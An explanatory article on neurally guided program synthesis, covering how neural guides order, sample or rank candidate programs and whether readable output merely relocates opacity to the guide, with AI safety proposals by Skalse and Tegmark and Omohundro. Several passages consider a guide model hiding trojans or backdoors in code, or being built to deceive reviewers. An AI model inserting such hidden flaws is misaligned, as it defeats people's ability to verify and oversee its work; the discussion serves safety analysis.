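# Relocated opacity in neurally guided program synthesis

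## How a neural network guides a search for programs

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. *Neurosymbolic Models for Computer Graphics* (Ritchie, Guerrero and colleagues, 2023) dates the first paper with a synthesis algorithm to 1957. The technique reached office workers in 2013, when Excel added FlashFill, which derives a small data-editing program from examples the user provides. Most synthesizers of that period relied on logic and systematic search. From the mid-2010s, researchers also began to train neural networks on large collections of programs and use them to guide the search, so that it looks first where a solution is likely to be. People can read the code such a system returns but not the network that led the search to it, and whether this matters for safety is disputed.

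### From a specification to a program

A synthesis task starts with a *specification*, the condition a program must satisfy before the system accepts it. The specification can be a few input-output examples, a test suite, a score to reach, or a formal statement in logic. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) uses formal statements. One of its examples is a function that inserts a number into a list. One property the function must satisfy is that, for every number and every list, the output list contains the number.

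The system also needs a language to write in. General-purpose languages such as C++ allow so many programs that most synthesis research instead uses a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language built for one kind of task. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) designed one for lists of whole numbers. A program in it is a sequence of calls to functions such as SORT, REVERSE and MAXIMUM, and the programmer cannot write a loop. A narrow language leaves fewer programs to search through, but many problems have no solution in it.

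Any program the system considers is a *candidate*. A *checker*, a procedure with no neural network in it, determines whether the candidate meets the specification. When the specification is a set of examples, the checker runs the candidate on each input and compares the outputs, which is quick. A formal statement about all inputs takes more work to check, and Egolf and Tripakis's tool does this in two steps. It first looks for a counterexample. For example, a faulty insertion function might return the empty list whenever its input list is empty. Inserting 1 into an empty list then gives a result that doesn't contain 1, so the candidate fails. If the tool finds no counterexample, it attempts a proof with a theorem prover, and if that fails, it prompts the user to try one by hand.

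A candidate that passes the checker is a *fitting program*, and there may be several. Suppose a user wants a program that turns a list into a number and gives two examples, [3, 1, 2] → 3 and [4, 2, 1, 3] → 4. At least three simple programs fit, returning the list's first element, its largest element or its length. Balog and colleagues' language can express each in a single call. It has no length function, but COUNT (>0) counts the positive entries, which gives the length when every entry is positive.

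| Program | In DeepCoder's language | [3, 1, 2] | [4, 2, 1, 3] | [5, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First element | HEAD | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Largest element | MAXIMUM | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Length | COUNT (>0) | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The programs give different outputs on [5, 9], and the two examples don't show which one the user wanted. This is *underdetermination*, where several programs fit the specification but behave differently on inputs it does not cover. The system still has to return one program, so it needs a *selection rule*. Balog and colleagues therefore split synthesis into a search problem (finding programs consistent with the examples) and a ranking problem (deciding which of them to return). They note that a popular rule is to return the shortest program, but HEAD and MAXIMUM are equally short. Many systems stop at the first fitting program they find, so the order of their search also serves as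 the selection rule.

### Why unguided search fails

The simplest synthesizer goes through every program in the language, shortest first, and runs the checker on each. An alphabet of S symbols gives S^L strings of length L, so 10 symbols and length 20 give 10^20 candidates. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how soon the method becomes impractical. At a million checks per second, the search would take about three million years. Many of those strings are not valid programs, and many valid programs do the same thing as a shorter one. Good synthesizers exploit both facts, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length.

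The obstacle is computing time, and much less the number of examples. Singhal and colleagues make this precise with a standard result from learning theory. Assume that some program of length L gives the right answer on every input, that the m examples are an independent random sample, and that the synthesizer returns the first program to fit them all. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned program's error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most

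(L ln S + ln(2L²/δ)) / m.

For S = 10, L = 20 and δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 56, so roughly 560 examples keep the error below 10%. Doubling the program's length nearly doubles the examples needed, whereas it squares the number of candidates. (Two examples, as in the list task above, are far too few for the bound to rule anything out.)

A domain-specific language delays the point at which there are too many programs to search. Programs in DeepCoder's language are built from whole functions instead of single characters, so useful programs are very short. The set the researchers searched for three-call solutions contains about 2 million programs, which a computer can get through in moments, but for five calls the number is already around 10^10.

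### The three jobs of a guide

A *guide* is a neural network that orders, proposes or ranks candidate programs. All three jobs involve scoring programs. *Herb.jl* (2025), a paper on a software library for program synthesis, defines a heuristic as any function that takes a possible program and returns a score for its quality. A system can use such scores to decide what to try next, discard candidates, or rank solutions it already has.

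DeepCoder is an early example of using a neural network to order a systematic search. From the input-output examples, its network estimates how probable it is that the target program contains each of 34 functions and function arguments in the language. It does not write the program itself. The examples often indicate which functions are needed. In one case from the paper, every number in the output is negative and a multiple of 4, and the numbers are in decreasing order, which suggests a program that filters out the non-negative numbers, multiplies by 4, sorts and reverses. Balog and colleagues trained the network on programs they generated automatically, along with matching inputs and outputs.

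In one version, the search starts with only the most probable functions. If it finds no fitting program, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues take search time to be proportional to C^T, where C is the number of available functions and T is the number of calls in the program. For five calls, going from 34 functions to 10 therefore cuts the work by a factor of about 450, provided the ten include the ones the solution needs. In the experiment with three-call programs, the network's guidance reduced the time needed to solve 60% of the tasks from 861 to 27 milliseconds, compared with a search that ordered functions by how common they were across all programs.

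Large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and code, can supply the same kind of order. But a search may extend millions of partial programs per task, so calling a large model at each step is impractical. In *Narcissus*, Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) therefore ask the model for a small batch of complete programs before the search begins and break these into syntax trees. During the search, each possible next step gets a score that depends largely on how often that step appears in the same surroundings in the model's programs. Steps that appear in none of these programs keep a small positive score, so the search can still reach them. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the method solved 40% of tasks, while the model's own programs solved 13%. Both figures are for programs in one hand-designed language that is rare in training data,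 so they do not measure how well language models solve such puzzles in general.

Egolf and Tripakis consult the language model during the search, at the level of single tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Their synthesizer uses those probabilities to decide which partial program to extend, while symbolic tools discard partial programs that no completion could make correct. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the synthesizer solved 30 of 32 benchmark problems, compared with 22 for the best configuration without a language model and none for the model alone. Egolf and Tripakis deliberately chose small, publicly available models and did not compare them with the largest commercial ones, so the model's failure on its own is only weak evidence of what a stronger model could do unaided.

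In one approach, the network writes complete candidate programs and a checker tests them. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives an early example, RobustFill, which learned a probability distribution over text-editing programs, conditional on the user's examples, and generated likely programs from it. The most likely program may still be wrong. MIT's *Lecture 22*, part of a course on program synthesis, argues that because the specification is a hard constraint, the learned distribution should guide a search for a program that satisfies it.

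Singhal and colleagues' system, LLM-PV, is a present-day version with a general language model as the guide. The researchers put some of the labelled examples in the prompt, and the model answers with a candidate program. An external program compiles the candidate, runs it, and measures its error on the remaining examples, the *held-out data*, which the model has not seen. The system does not tell the model how its earlier candidates scored on those data. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the candidate with the lowest held-out error. Drawing programs of length L uniformly at random would take about S^L attempts to find the right one, so the success of the search depends on how much probability the model places on good candidates. From 200 labelled examples, the system often recovered the exact rule in tasks such as recognising palindromes or computing parity. For prime numbers, the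 model first proposed rules about digits, then rules about remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a well-known algorithm. The model must have learned this test in training, since 200 labelled numbers could hardly suggest it to a learner that had never met it.

Chaudhuri's survey also describes systems in which a neural network guides the search more loosely. FunSearch uses a language model to direct an evolutionary search over programs, and has found mathematical objects that way. SWE-agent calls a language model repeatedly and lets it edit files and run tests in a software project.

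**Ranking programs that fit.** A guide can also rank the programs that have passed the checker. According to Balog and colleagues, FlashFill's ranker learns from tasks whose correct program is known, and it learns to score that program above the others that fit the same examples. The technique resembles a branch of machine learning older than today's deep networks, but a neural network can also do the ranking. For the list task, such a ranker would have to place HEAD, MAXIMUM or COUNT (>0) first, and it could base that choice only on what users wanted in other tasks.

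AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions that Chaudhuri also covers, uses a neural network less directly in choosing a program. The network generates additional inputs, and the system runs its candidate programs on them, groups the programs that behave alike, and picks one from each group for final use. The input [5, 9] would separate the three list programs, but [7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] would leave them together because its first element, its largest element and its length are all 7. The inputs the network happens to generate therefore determine which programs count as different, even though the network doesn't score any programs at this stage.

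### What people can read in a program and in a network

*Opacity* is people's inability to learn, by inspecting a system, the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) treats opacity as the absence of transparency and divides transparency into three levels. The account concerns systems that remain opaque to skilled people with full access to them, and leaves aside opacity caused by trade secrecy or a lack of technical training.

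*Algorithmic transparency*, which Creel also calls functional transparency, is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. A system can be transparent in any one of these ways without the others.

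A short program in a domain-specific language has functional and structural transparency. Anyone who knows what functions such as MAXIMUM do knows the rule the program follows, and in a program of four or five calls a reader can follow how each call contributes to the result. Structural transparency stops at the language's built-in functions, because the language hides their code. That code can contain errors. Creel describes cosmologists who found coding errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages that should have agreed.

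A program's shortness matters as much to human understanding as its being code. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the fittest, can produce code so long and unintuitive that people cannot work out its algorithm. A person could in principle trace such a program line by line, but tracing a large one could take longer than a human lifetime.

A program's text does not provide run transparency by itself. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the source code would not reveal this fault. If the program is short, an engineer can at least get run transparency easily by logging the input and every intermediate value.

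A trained network lacks algorithmic transparency. People wrote the learning algorithm and understand it, but nobody wrote down the rule that the network has learned. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, observes that nothing in such a network is hidden in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected. A reader still cannot tell from the weights which rule the network follows. Duede concludes that deep networks lack structural transparency too, because it is unclear how the weights realise the learned rule. Creel allows that someone with the weights and an input could trace the response of every neuron and in that sense know how the code works, but the trace would not explain why the network gave its answer.

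A guide can have as much run transparency as a program, because its operators can record the data, the hardware and the outputs. Singhal and colleagues log every program their model proposes and the result of running it, so an auditor can see the candidates and their scores. In the list task, such a log might show that HEAD came before MAXIMUM, but it would not show the rule in the weights that produced this order.

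## The argument that opacity is only moved, and the main reply

A log that puts HEAD before MAXIMUM without showing why is a small instance of what critics of neurally guided synthesis object to. They accept that people can read the returned program. Their complaint is about how the system came to return it:

1. Which program the system returns depends on the guide.
2. People cannot learn, by inspecting the guide, the rules by which it proposes, orders or ranks candidates.
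3. Therefore people cannot learn why the system returned this program and not another.
4. For the same reason, they cannot learn which program it will write for the next task.
5. Therefore the readable program has only moved the opacity, from the answer to the choice of answer.

*Relocated opacity* is opacity in the guide that determined which program the system returned, rather than in the program itself. If people inspect one program and then use it for years, the worry is that the guide led the system to return a bad program and nobody noticed. If the system writes a new program for every task, its users also depend on its *effective behaviour*, which is what the whole system does across tasks, including which programs it writes.

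*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, makes a similar argument under the name "Explainability Paradox". The field set out to overcome the opacity of deep learning, but the neural parts of its systems remain largely opaque. Even with the finished program, it is often hard to understand why the network steered the search towards it. The review still calls a readable program a considerable improvement over a black-box model, so it supports the argument's premises about the guide but not its conclusion that opacity has *only* moved.

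An older survey, *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), illustrates the improvement by comparing two black boxes that each produce a program from a set of constraints. One shows the user the program, while the other hides it and returns only outputs, much as a neural network does when it learns a task directly. A user who sees the program can more easily tell whether it is always, sometimes or never correct, and guarantees are much harder to establish when it is hidden. But the user cannot see how either box arrived at its program.

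Singhal and colleagues make the stronger claim that their system, LLM-PV, makes the learning process transparent as well as the program, because the model's reasoning trace links each new candidate to the errors it was meant to fix. This answers part of the complaint, since anyone can rerun a rejected candidate and confirm that it fails. But the model also generated the stated reasons for trying the next candidate, and rerunning programs cannot confirm that those reasons describe how the model arrived at that candidate.

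### Whether learned programs stay readable

The relocation argument assumes that the final program is readable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes a similar assumption in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a causal diagram of a wet pavement. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram looks easy to understand largely because of its labels, which play no part in the mathematics. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity.

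If random strings replaced the labels, a reader would have to work out what each node stands for, which is the same problem researchers face with neurons. Wentworth takes interpretability to be exactly this matching of a model's internal parts to things in the world. On his account, people cannot check that a node labelled "tree" reliably represents trees, just as they cannot for a neuron. He adds that the label may do harm by making people think they know what the node means. The claim has had some influence. In a LessWrong thread, *why are neuro symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI safety*, one participant answered with a link to Wentworth's post, and another agreed that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning.

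Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought its title too strong. One pointed out that a symbolic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, though the advantage means little if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another noted that people who use a probabilistic model directly already know the procedure that draws conclusions from it, and that discovering that a neural network was running the same procedure would be major progress in interpretability. Wentworth partly accepted this, but replied that a network and a probabilistic model, taken without the inference procedure, have basically the same structure.

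A third objection was that the comparison confuses the kind of model with how it was made. The models people usually call interpretable were written by hand, and a neural network would be interpretable too if somebody had chosen the meaning of each neuron in advance. This objection defends hand-written models, but it does little to weaken Wentworth's claim about learned ones.

Program synthesis falls between the two cases, since a system finds the program but people design the language. A researcher in probabilistic programming argued in the same discussion that this design gives synthesized programs a structure people can understand. A sceptic agreed for a small model of handwritten characters but doubted that this would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Another reply was that people have built large symbolic models they can work with,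 such as the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, though program synthesis is still at an early stage in producing anything comparable.

Wentworth's objection has little force against the programs in the list task. MAXIMUM names a function with fixed behaviour, and a reader who met it under a random name could recover its meaning by running it on a few lists. That meaning doesn't depend on anything outside the program. A medical program with a variable called "severe" is different, because its text cannot show whether the variable tracks severe illness in real patients. Formulas can also be hard to understand even when every symbol is clear. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) describes heuristics evolved with a language model as readable but not interpretable, because users could not efficiently predict their results.

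### Trusting the program without trusting its author

Defenders of guided synthesis can grant that the guide is opaque and may stay so. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023) that this need not matter. A reader can verify a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, he argues, but to trust a chess move, the reader must either trust the player or be good at chess. Most of the outputs people want from advanced AI are more like the chess move. People can try to verify each output, or to establish that the network or its training is trustworthy. Skalse proposes that the network instead write an interpretable program, which then produces the outputs.

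His example is a medical adviser that must never recommend homeopathy. Developers can train a language model to avoid recommending it and then test whether prompts can make the model do so, but they cannot test every input and do not understand the model's internal calculations. If the model instead writes a symbolic expert system, a program that reasons from explicit rules, they might be able to verify that no input leads to the forbidden advice. Their confidence would then depend on the rules, regardless of whether they trusted the model.

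Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, base a safety programme on this separation. They want powerful deployed AI to consist of software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people keep responsibility for the specification. The proposal depends on the claim that "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." A network learns well because it is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then improve all the weights a little at a time. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided by such calculations. Once training is over, a network is only one way of carrying out a parallel computation, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that conventional software can be just as efficient.

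This claim is about the finished program, so it does not contradict the premises of the relocation argument, which place the opacity in learning. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave a black box at the learning stage, where critics say the opacity goes, and rely on proof to make it harmless. They also assume that conventional code can replicate what a powerful network does. This is far from certain because, as they note, machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything that people know how to code.

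A later experiment gives the assumption some support. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, describes a method for extracting programs from recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Each network had learned one algorithmic task. The method converts the network into a finite state machine (a list of states and the transitions between them), searches for a formula that captures the transitions, and writes the result as Python. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs without access to the trained networks, solved 30. Because the program comes from the network itself, the network's rule has become readable for the tasks solved, and its opacity has not moved elsewhere. But the method failed on almost half the tasks even though each network had learned only one, and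 a general language model used as a guide has learned far more than one algorithm.

Duede defends the use of opaque networks without requiring that they be made interpretable. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when a network's output is itself the finding, or the basis of a high-stakes decision, because the reasons for accepting the output then lie inside the network. Opacity is harmless when the network only suggests where to look and researchers justify the result by other means.

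One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of a knot and its *signature*, a number that describes the knot algebraically. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three inputs that most affected its predictions. From these they formulated a conjecture, used a computer to construct knots that violated it, refined it and proved the result. The proof makes no reference to the network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) extends the argument to machine-written proofs that are too long for people to check, provided a transparent proof checker confirms them.

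The other case concerns earthquake aftershocks. Researchers scored forecasts of where aftershocks will occur on a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. The best available theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85, which suggested that the theory was missing something. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, and none of them was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede holds that the improved theory is justified because it fits physical first principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than its predecessor. This is weaker support than a proof, but again none of it depends on how the network works.

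Program synthesis can have the same division built in. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) describes its system as combining fast neural proposals with rigorous symbolic checking. One test uses an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as swapping the phrases on either side. From 14 example instructions and their results, the system must learn to carry out 10 new ones. The network proposes complete sets of rules. The checker applies each set to the examples, and the search stops at the first set that reproduces them all.

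The system scored 98.75% on the new instructions, above the average for people who had taken the same test. When the researchers removed the search and took the network's most probable output at each step, the score fell to 37.5%. A different network, which translated instructions directly without producing any rules, scored 25%. The accepted rules need not be the ones the network gave the highest probability, so the check can correct the network's mistakes as well as record them. The gain is large, but the task favoured the system because the researchers had trained the network on thousands of rule systems from the same general family.

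### Objections to Skalse's proposal

Commenters on Skalse's post questioned the step from an untrusted model to a trusted program. One asked how developers would first establish that the model is safe, if writing such a program takes an uninterpretable AI with general, human-level abilities. Skalse answered that in theory they do not need to, provided they can verify its output independently. He conceded that in practice the model has to be reasonably aligned, at least enough that developers can get it to write code without hiding trojans or backdoors they cannot detect. He expects this to be much easier than aligning an independent agent, because a system can write software without having lasting goals of its own.

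Given this concession, the strength of the reply depends on how the program is checked. A proof checker judges a proof in the same way whether its author is honest or malicious, but a human reviewer may miss a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden. When people check the program by reading its code, confidence in the program therefore still depends partly on the guide, or on evidence that reviewers can find the flaws it might insert.

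Another commenter doubted that the program exists, arguing that intelligence may be too detailed and messy for anyone to write down as interpretable code, and that doing so may be harder than building an opaque system with the same abilities. Skalse replied that interpretability research would then fail too, because a full interpretation of a network that does, for example, a chief executive's job would amount to an interpretable program for that job. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers interpretability, but it does not show that a language model could find the program. Skalse acknowledges that a model may be unable to write programs for everything it can do itself.

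Another objection was that interesting tasks have many edge cases, and a stack of ad hoc rules may break on them more often than a trained network would. Transparency would help developers understand each failure but would not prevent it. Skalse had no explicit counterexample, but replied that the main drawback of hand-written systems was the labour they required. A large team of experts spent four years on IBM Watson, and he argued that a fleet of language models could supply far more labour than that in a weekend. He also accepted some loss of performance in return for transparency, provided it was not too large. The proposal therefore depends on language models supplying this labour, and on careful rules being able to cover the edge cases at all.

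### What each argument leaves out

The relocation argument is sound as far as its fourth line, but its conclusion is wrong to say that opacity is "only" moved, because some of it is removed. Suppose the system returns MAXIMUM in the list task. Nobody can say why it chose MAXIMUM over HEAD or COUNT (>0), but its users can tell what the program will do with [5, 9] and every other list. If a neural network had answered the two examples directly, they would know neither why it gave those answers nor what it would do with other lists. Checking also removes every candidate that gets the examples wrong, however much the guide favoured it, so the unexplained choice is only among programs that fit the examples.

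How much that choice matters depends partly on whether the search can cover the whole space of programs. DeepCoder's set of three-call programs is small enough for a computer to try them all. If exactly one program fits, an exhaustive search will find it with or without the network, which affects only how long the search takes. If the space is too large to search completely, the network also influences whether the system finds a good program at all.

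The claim about the next task needs a similar qualification. People cannot tell from the guide which program it will propose, but they can know that the program will meet the specification if the system returns only programs that do. The search by Nye and colleagues does not guarantee this, because when time runs out it returns the set of rules that reproduced the most examples, even if those rules failed on others.

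The reply works only if the check covers everything that matters. The comparison with proofs works so well because a theorem states exactly what its proof has to establish, but a specification may state much less than its author wants. Suppose the specification for the function that inserts a number into a list required only that the output contain the number. A program that discarded the old list and returned just the new number would meet this requirement, and a proof that it did would be valid. Similarly, a guarantee that a medical program never recommends homeopathy doesn't establish that it recommends the right dose of anything else.

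Skalse's other example has the same problem. A readable chess program lets people see how it selects its moves, but not whether the moves are good, which may be as hard to verify for the program as it was for a single move. Verifying one move involves looking at one position, but trusting the program based on its code requires confidence about every position it could encounter.

Duede's case from knot theory also differs from program synthesis because the knot theorem does not compete with other theorems. If the network had pointed the mathematicians elsewhere, they might have proved something different, and both results would be true, so an opaque choice of what to look for does little harm. Programs that fit the same examples do compete, because they disagree on new inputs and the user will run only one of them. An opaque choice among them can therefore decide what happens to the user.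 Duede's own condition also excludes many synthesized programs. He requires a justification independent of the network and regards even good performance on test data as short of what most disciplines demand, and passing two examples is much weaker evidence than that.

Which argument is right about a given system therefore depends on the answers to these questions:

- Does the specification cover all the behaviour that people care about, or only the part that was easy to write down?
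- How many of the programs that meet it behave differently, and would any of them do harm?
- Does the evidence for the program come from somewhere other than the guide, and would it still hold if the guide had been built to deceive?
- Can reviewers find the flaws that the specification misses, including ones that somebody has hidden?
- Will people examine this program before they rely on it, or will the system have written and run the next one before anyone has looked?

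## How the guide affects which programs are found

Suppose a system runs every one-call program on the two examples of the list task and returns the shortest one that fits, breaking ties alphabetically. It returns HEAD even if a guide puts MAXIMUM or COUNT (>0) first, because it compares all the fitting programs before choosing. If the system instead stops at the first program that fits, a guide that puts MAXIMUM first makes it return MAXIMUM.

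The guide affects the speed of the search but not its result if the search covers every program that could be the answer and the selection rule depends only on the programs and the specification, not on the guide's scores or the search order. Two guides with opposite preferences then lead to the same program, so the result does not depend on whether anyone understands the guides.

Meeting these conditions takes a lot of computation. To return the simplest program that fits, measured by length for example, the system has to rule out every simpler one, even if the guide proposed the right program immediately. A search that starts with the simplest programs and works up does this without a guide. So under a fixed rule, a guide saves much time only if it lets the system dismiss many programs together.

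### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard search algorithm that can dismiss programs in this way. It builds programs step by step, starting from an empty program with a single gap. Each step fills a gap, perhaps creating new ones, and has a cost. A complete program that fails the specification counts as infinitely expensive. For each partial program u, the algorithm calculates

f(u) = g(u) + h(u),

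where g(u) is the cost so far and h(u) is an estimate of the cost of the cheapest way to finish. The guide supplies h. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the empty program on a list.
2. Take the entry with the lowest f off the list.
3. If it is a complete program, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise fill one of its gaps in every possible way, calculate f for each result, add the results to the list and go back to step 2.

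Suppose the list holds two partial programs, A and B, each one step from completion. A has cost 2 so far, and completing it adds 3, for a total of 5. B has cost 1 so far, and completing it adds 6, for a total of 7. The system should return A's completion, but whether it does depends on the estimates.

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | f(A) | f(B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | A's completion, cost 5; B never extended |
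| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A's completion, cost 5, after a wasted step on B |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | B's completion, cost 7 |

When A* returns a complete program of cost C, every other entry on the list has an f of at least C. If no estimate exceeds the true remaining cost, completing any of those entries would give a program of cost at least C, so no cheaper program exists. If the estimates exceed the true remaining cost by at most e, completing an entry would give a program of cost at least C − e, so the returned program's cost is at most e above the minimum. In the last row of the table, the estimate for A is 3 too high, and the returned program's cost is 2 above the minimum.

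Estimates that are too low only slow the search, but estimates that are too high can keep it from finding the best program. Someone building a guide could therefore keep A's completion from users just by having the guide give A a very high estimate.

Even a perfect guarantee covers only the cost of the program A* returns, not which program it is. HEAD and MAXIMUM are equally short, so A* could return either, and the guide's estimates could determine which it reached first. If e were as large as the cost of one extra symbol, A* could also return COUNT (>0).

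### Neural networks as estimates

*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks to compute h. Its method, NEAR, searches for programs that classify recorded behaviour, such as whether one mouse is sniffing another. One program it found labels a moment as sniffing if the mice are close together or accelerating at similar rates. A program's cost is the total cost of its parts plus its prediction error.

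NEAR estimates the remaining cost of a partial program by putting a neural network in each gap, training the hybrid on the task's data, and taking the error that remains as the estimate. A flexible enough network can do at least as well as any code that could fill the gap, so the hybrid's error should not exceed that of the best completion. The true remaining cost also includes the cost of the missing code, which cannot be negative, so the estimate should not exceed the true cost. These networks do not appear in the finished program.

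Shah and colleagues prove that a search with such estimates returns a program at most e worse than the best, but they give no value for e. The proof assumes that the networks can imitate every possible completion to within e, that training comes close to the best weights, and that there is enough data for the measured error to be near the true one. The assumption about training is the most worrying. If a network trains badly, its error stays large, so A* overestimates the remaining cost and leaves a good partial program at the bottom of the list.

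The researchers tested NEAR with A* and with a branch-and-bound search, which discards a partial program once its f exceeds the cost of the best complete program found so far. They compared both with four methods that don't use NEAR (enumeration, two kinds of random search and a genetic algorithm) and gave those four at least as much time. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification quality (1 is perfect), averaged over three runs.

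| Task | NEAR with A* | NEAR with branch and bound | Best search without NEAR | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, "sniff" | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.338 | 0.481 |
| Mice, "other" | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Fruit flies | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.868 | 0.964 |
| Basketball | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.950 |

Shah and colleagues' two NEAR searches do better than the alternatives on three of the tasks. On the task called "other", the genetic algorithm equals one NEAR search and slightly beats the second, although the paper describes the NEAR searches as consistently better. On "sniff", the two NEAR searches differ by 0.077 even though the same guarantee covers both. Chance may explain part of this gap, since there were only three runs and the researchers chose programs on one set of data and tested them on another. Still, the gap gives no reason to think that e is negligible.

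The guarantee is also only as useful as the cost function, which people choose. When simplicity had eight times its usual weight, the search for the lowest-cost program returned a short one that identified sniffing from where the mice were in the cage, with an F1 of 0.22. At the usual weight, it returned a longer program that also used speed and distance and had an F1 of 0.46.

### Searching in order of probability

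NEAR trains new networks for every task. Most guides instead learn from a large set of earlier tasks, and many produce probabilities. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) study how best to use these probabilities. Their network processes the examples once and assigns a probability to each rule of the language's grammar. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. A search algorithm with no neural network then uses these probabilities to look for a program that fits the examples.

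Fijalkow and colleagues' algorithm, Heap Search, generates every program exactly once, from most to least probable. If the wanted program is a random draw from the network's distribution, no other order needs fewer tries on average. They note that poor predictions may slow the search but do not affect its soundness (any program it returns fits) or its completeness (it eventually finds a fitting program if there is one). Completeness requires that the network give every necessary rule a nonzero probability and that the search have no time limit.

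Completeness does not determine which fitting program the system finds. If the system stops at the first fit, it returns whichever fitting program the network rated most probable. In the list task, three guides could lead a sound and complete search to three different programs.

When a search has a time limit, its speed can affect which programs it finds. Fijalkow and colleagues ran several search algorithms on 137 list-processing tasks, with the same network and a limit of 100 seconds and one million programs per task. Heap Search solved 97 tasks and a version of A* solved 85. Both generate the same programs in the same order, but Heap Search was about six times faster. With unlimited time, they would have solved the same tasks. Likewise, if a guide moves a program far enough down the order, a search with a time limit will not reach it.

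### Sampling on a limited budget

Many systems, including most that use language models, do not go through the programs in order. They draw candidates at random from the guide's distribution and stop after a fixed number. If the guide proposes a program with probability q on each independent draw, the probability that the program appears at least once in N draws is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

In the list task, suppose a guide proposes MAXIMUM with probability 0.60, HEAD with 0.30 and COUNT (>0) with 0.01. The remaining 0.09 goes to programs that fail the examples.

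| Program | q | Seen within 10 draws | Within 100 | Within 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXIMUM | 0.60 | 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| HEAD | 0.30 | 97.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| COUNT (>0) | 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |

If the user wanted the length of the list, a system that draws ten samples will miss the right program about nine times in ten. Neither the checker nor any selection rule can recover a program that was never sampled. A person who reviewed every sampled candidate would see HEAD and MAXIMUM pass both examples and might reasonably conclude that these were the only options. An exhaustive search would have found COUNT (>0) almost immediately, because that program is a single call.

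An auditor who suspects that a program is missing can test for it. If COUNT (>0) does not appear in 300 draws, its probability is very likely below 1%. But this test works only for programs the auditor has already thought of. The formula also assumes independent draws. If the system always takes the model's most probable next token, every draw gives the same program, so more draws do not help. If the system shows the model how earlier candidates failed, q changes from one draw to the next.

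Fijalkow and colleagues show how inefficient plain sampling can be, using an infinite series of programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the target program is drawn at random from this distribution, searching in order of probability takes two tries on average, while sampling from the same distribution takes infinitely many. This is because a program with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to find and is the target with probability p, so each program in the series adds 1 to the average.

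They also prove that, when the square roots of the guide's probabilities have a finite sum, the best distribution to sample from is those square roots rescaled to add up to 1. In their example this lowers the average to 5.83 tries. In the list task, if the remaining 0.09 belonged to a single failing program, the change would raise the probability of COUNT (>0) from 1% to about 5.8% per draw, and its chance of appearing within ten draws from about 10% to 45%. Sampling this way leaves the opaque network unchanged but makes the search less likely to miss programs to which the network gives a low probability.

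### DreamCoder's library and network

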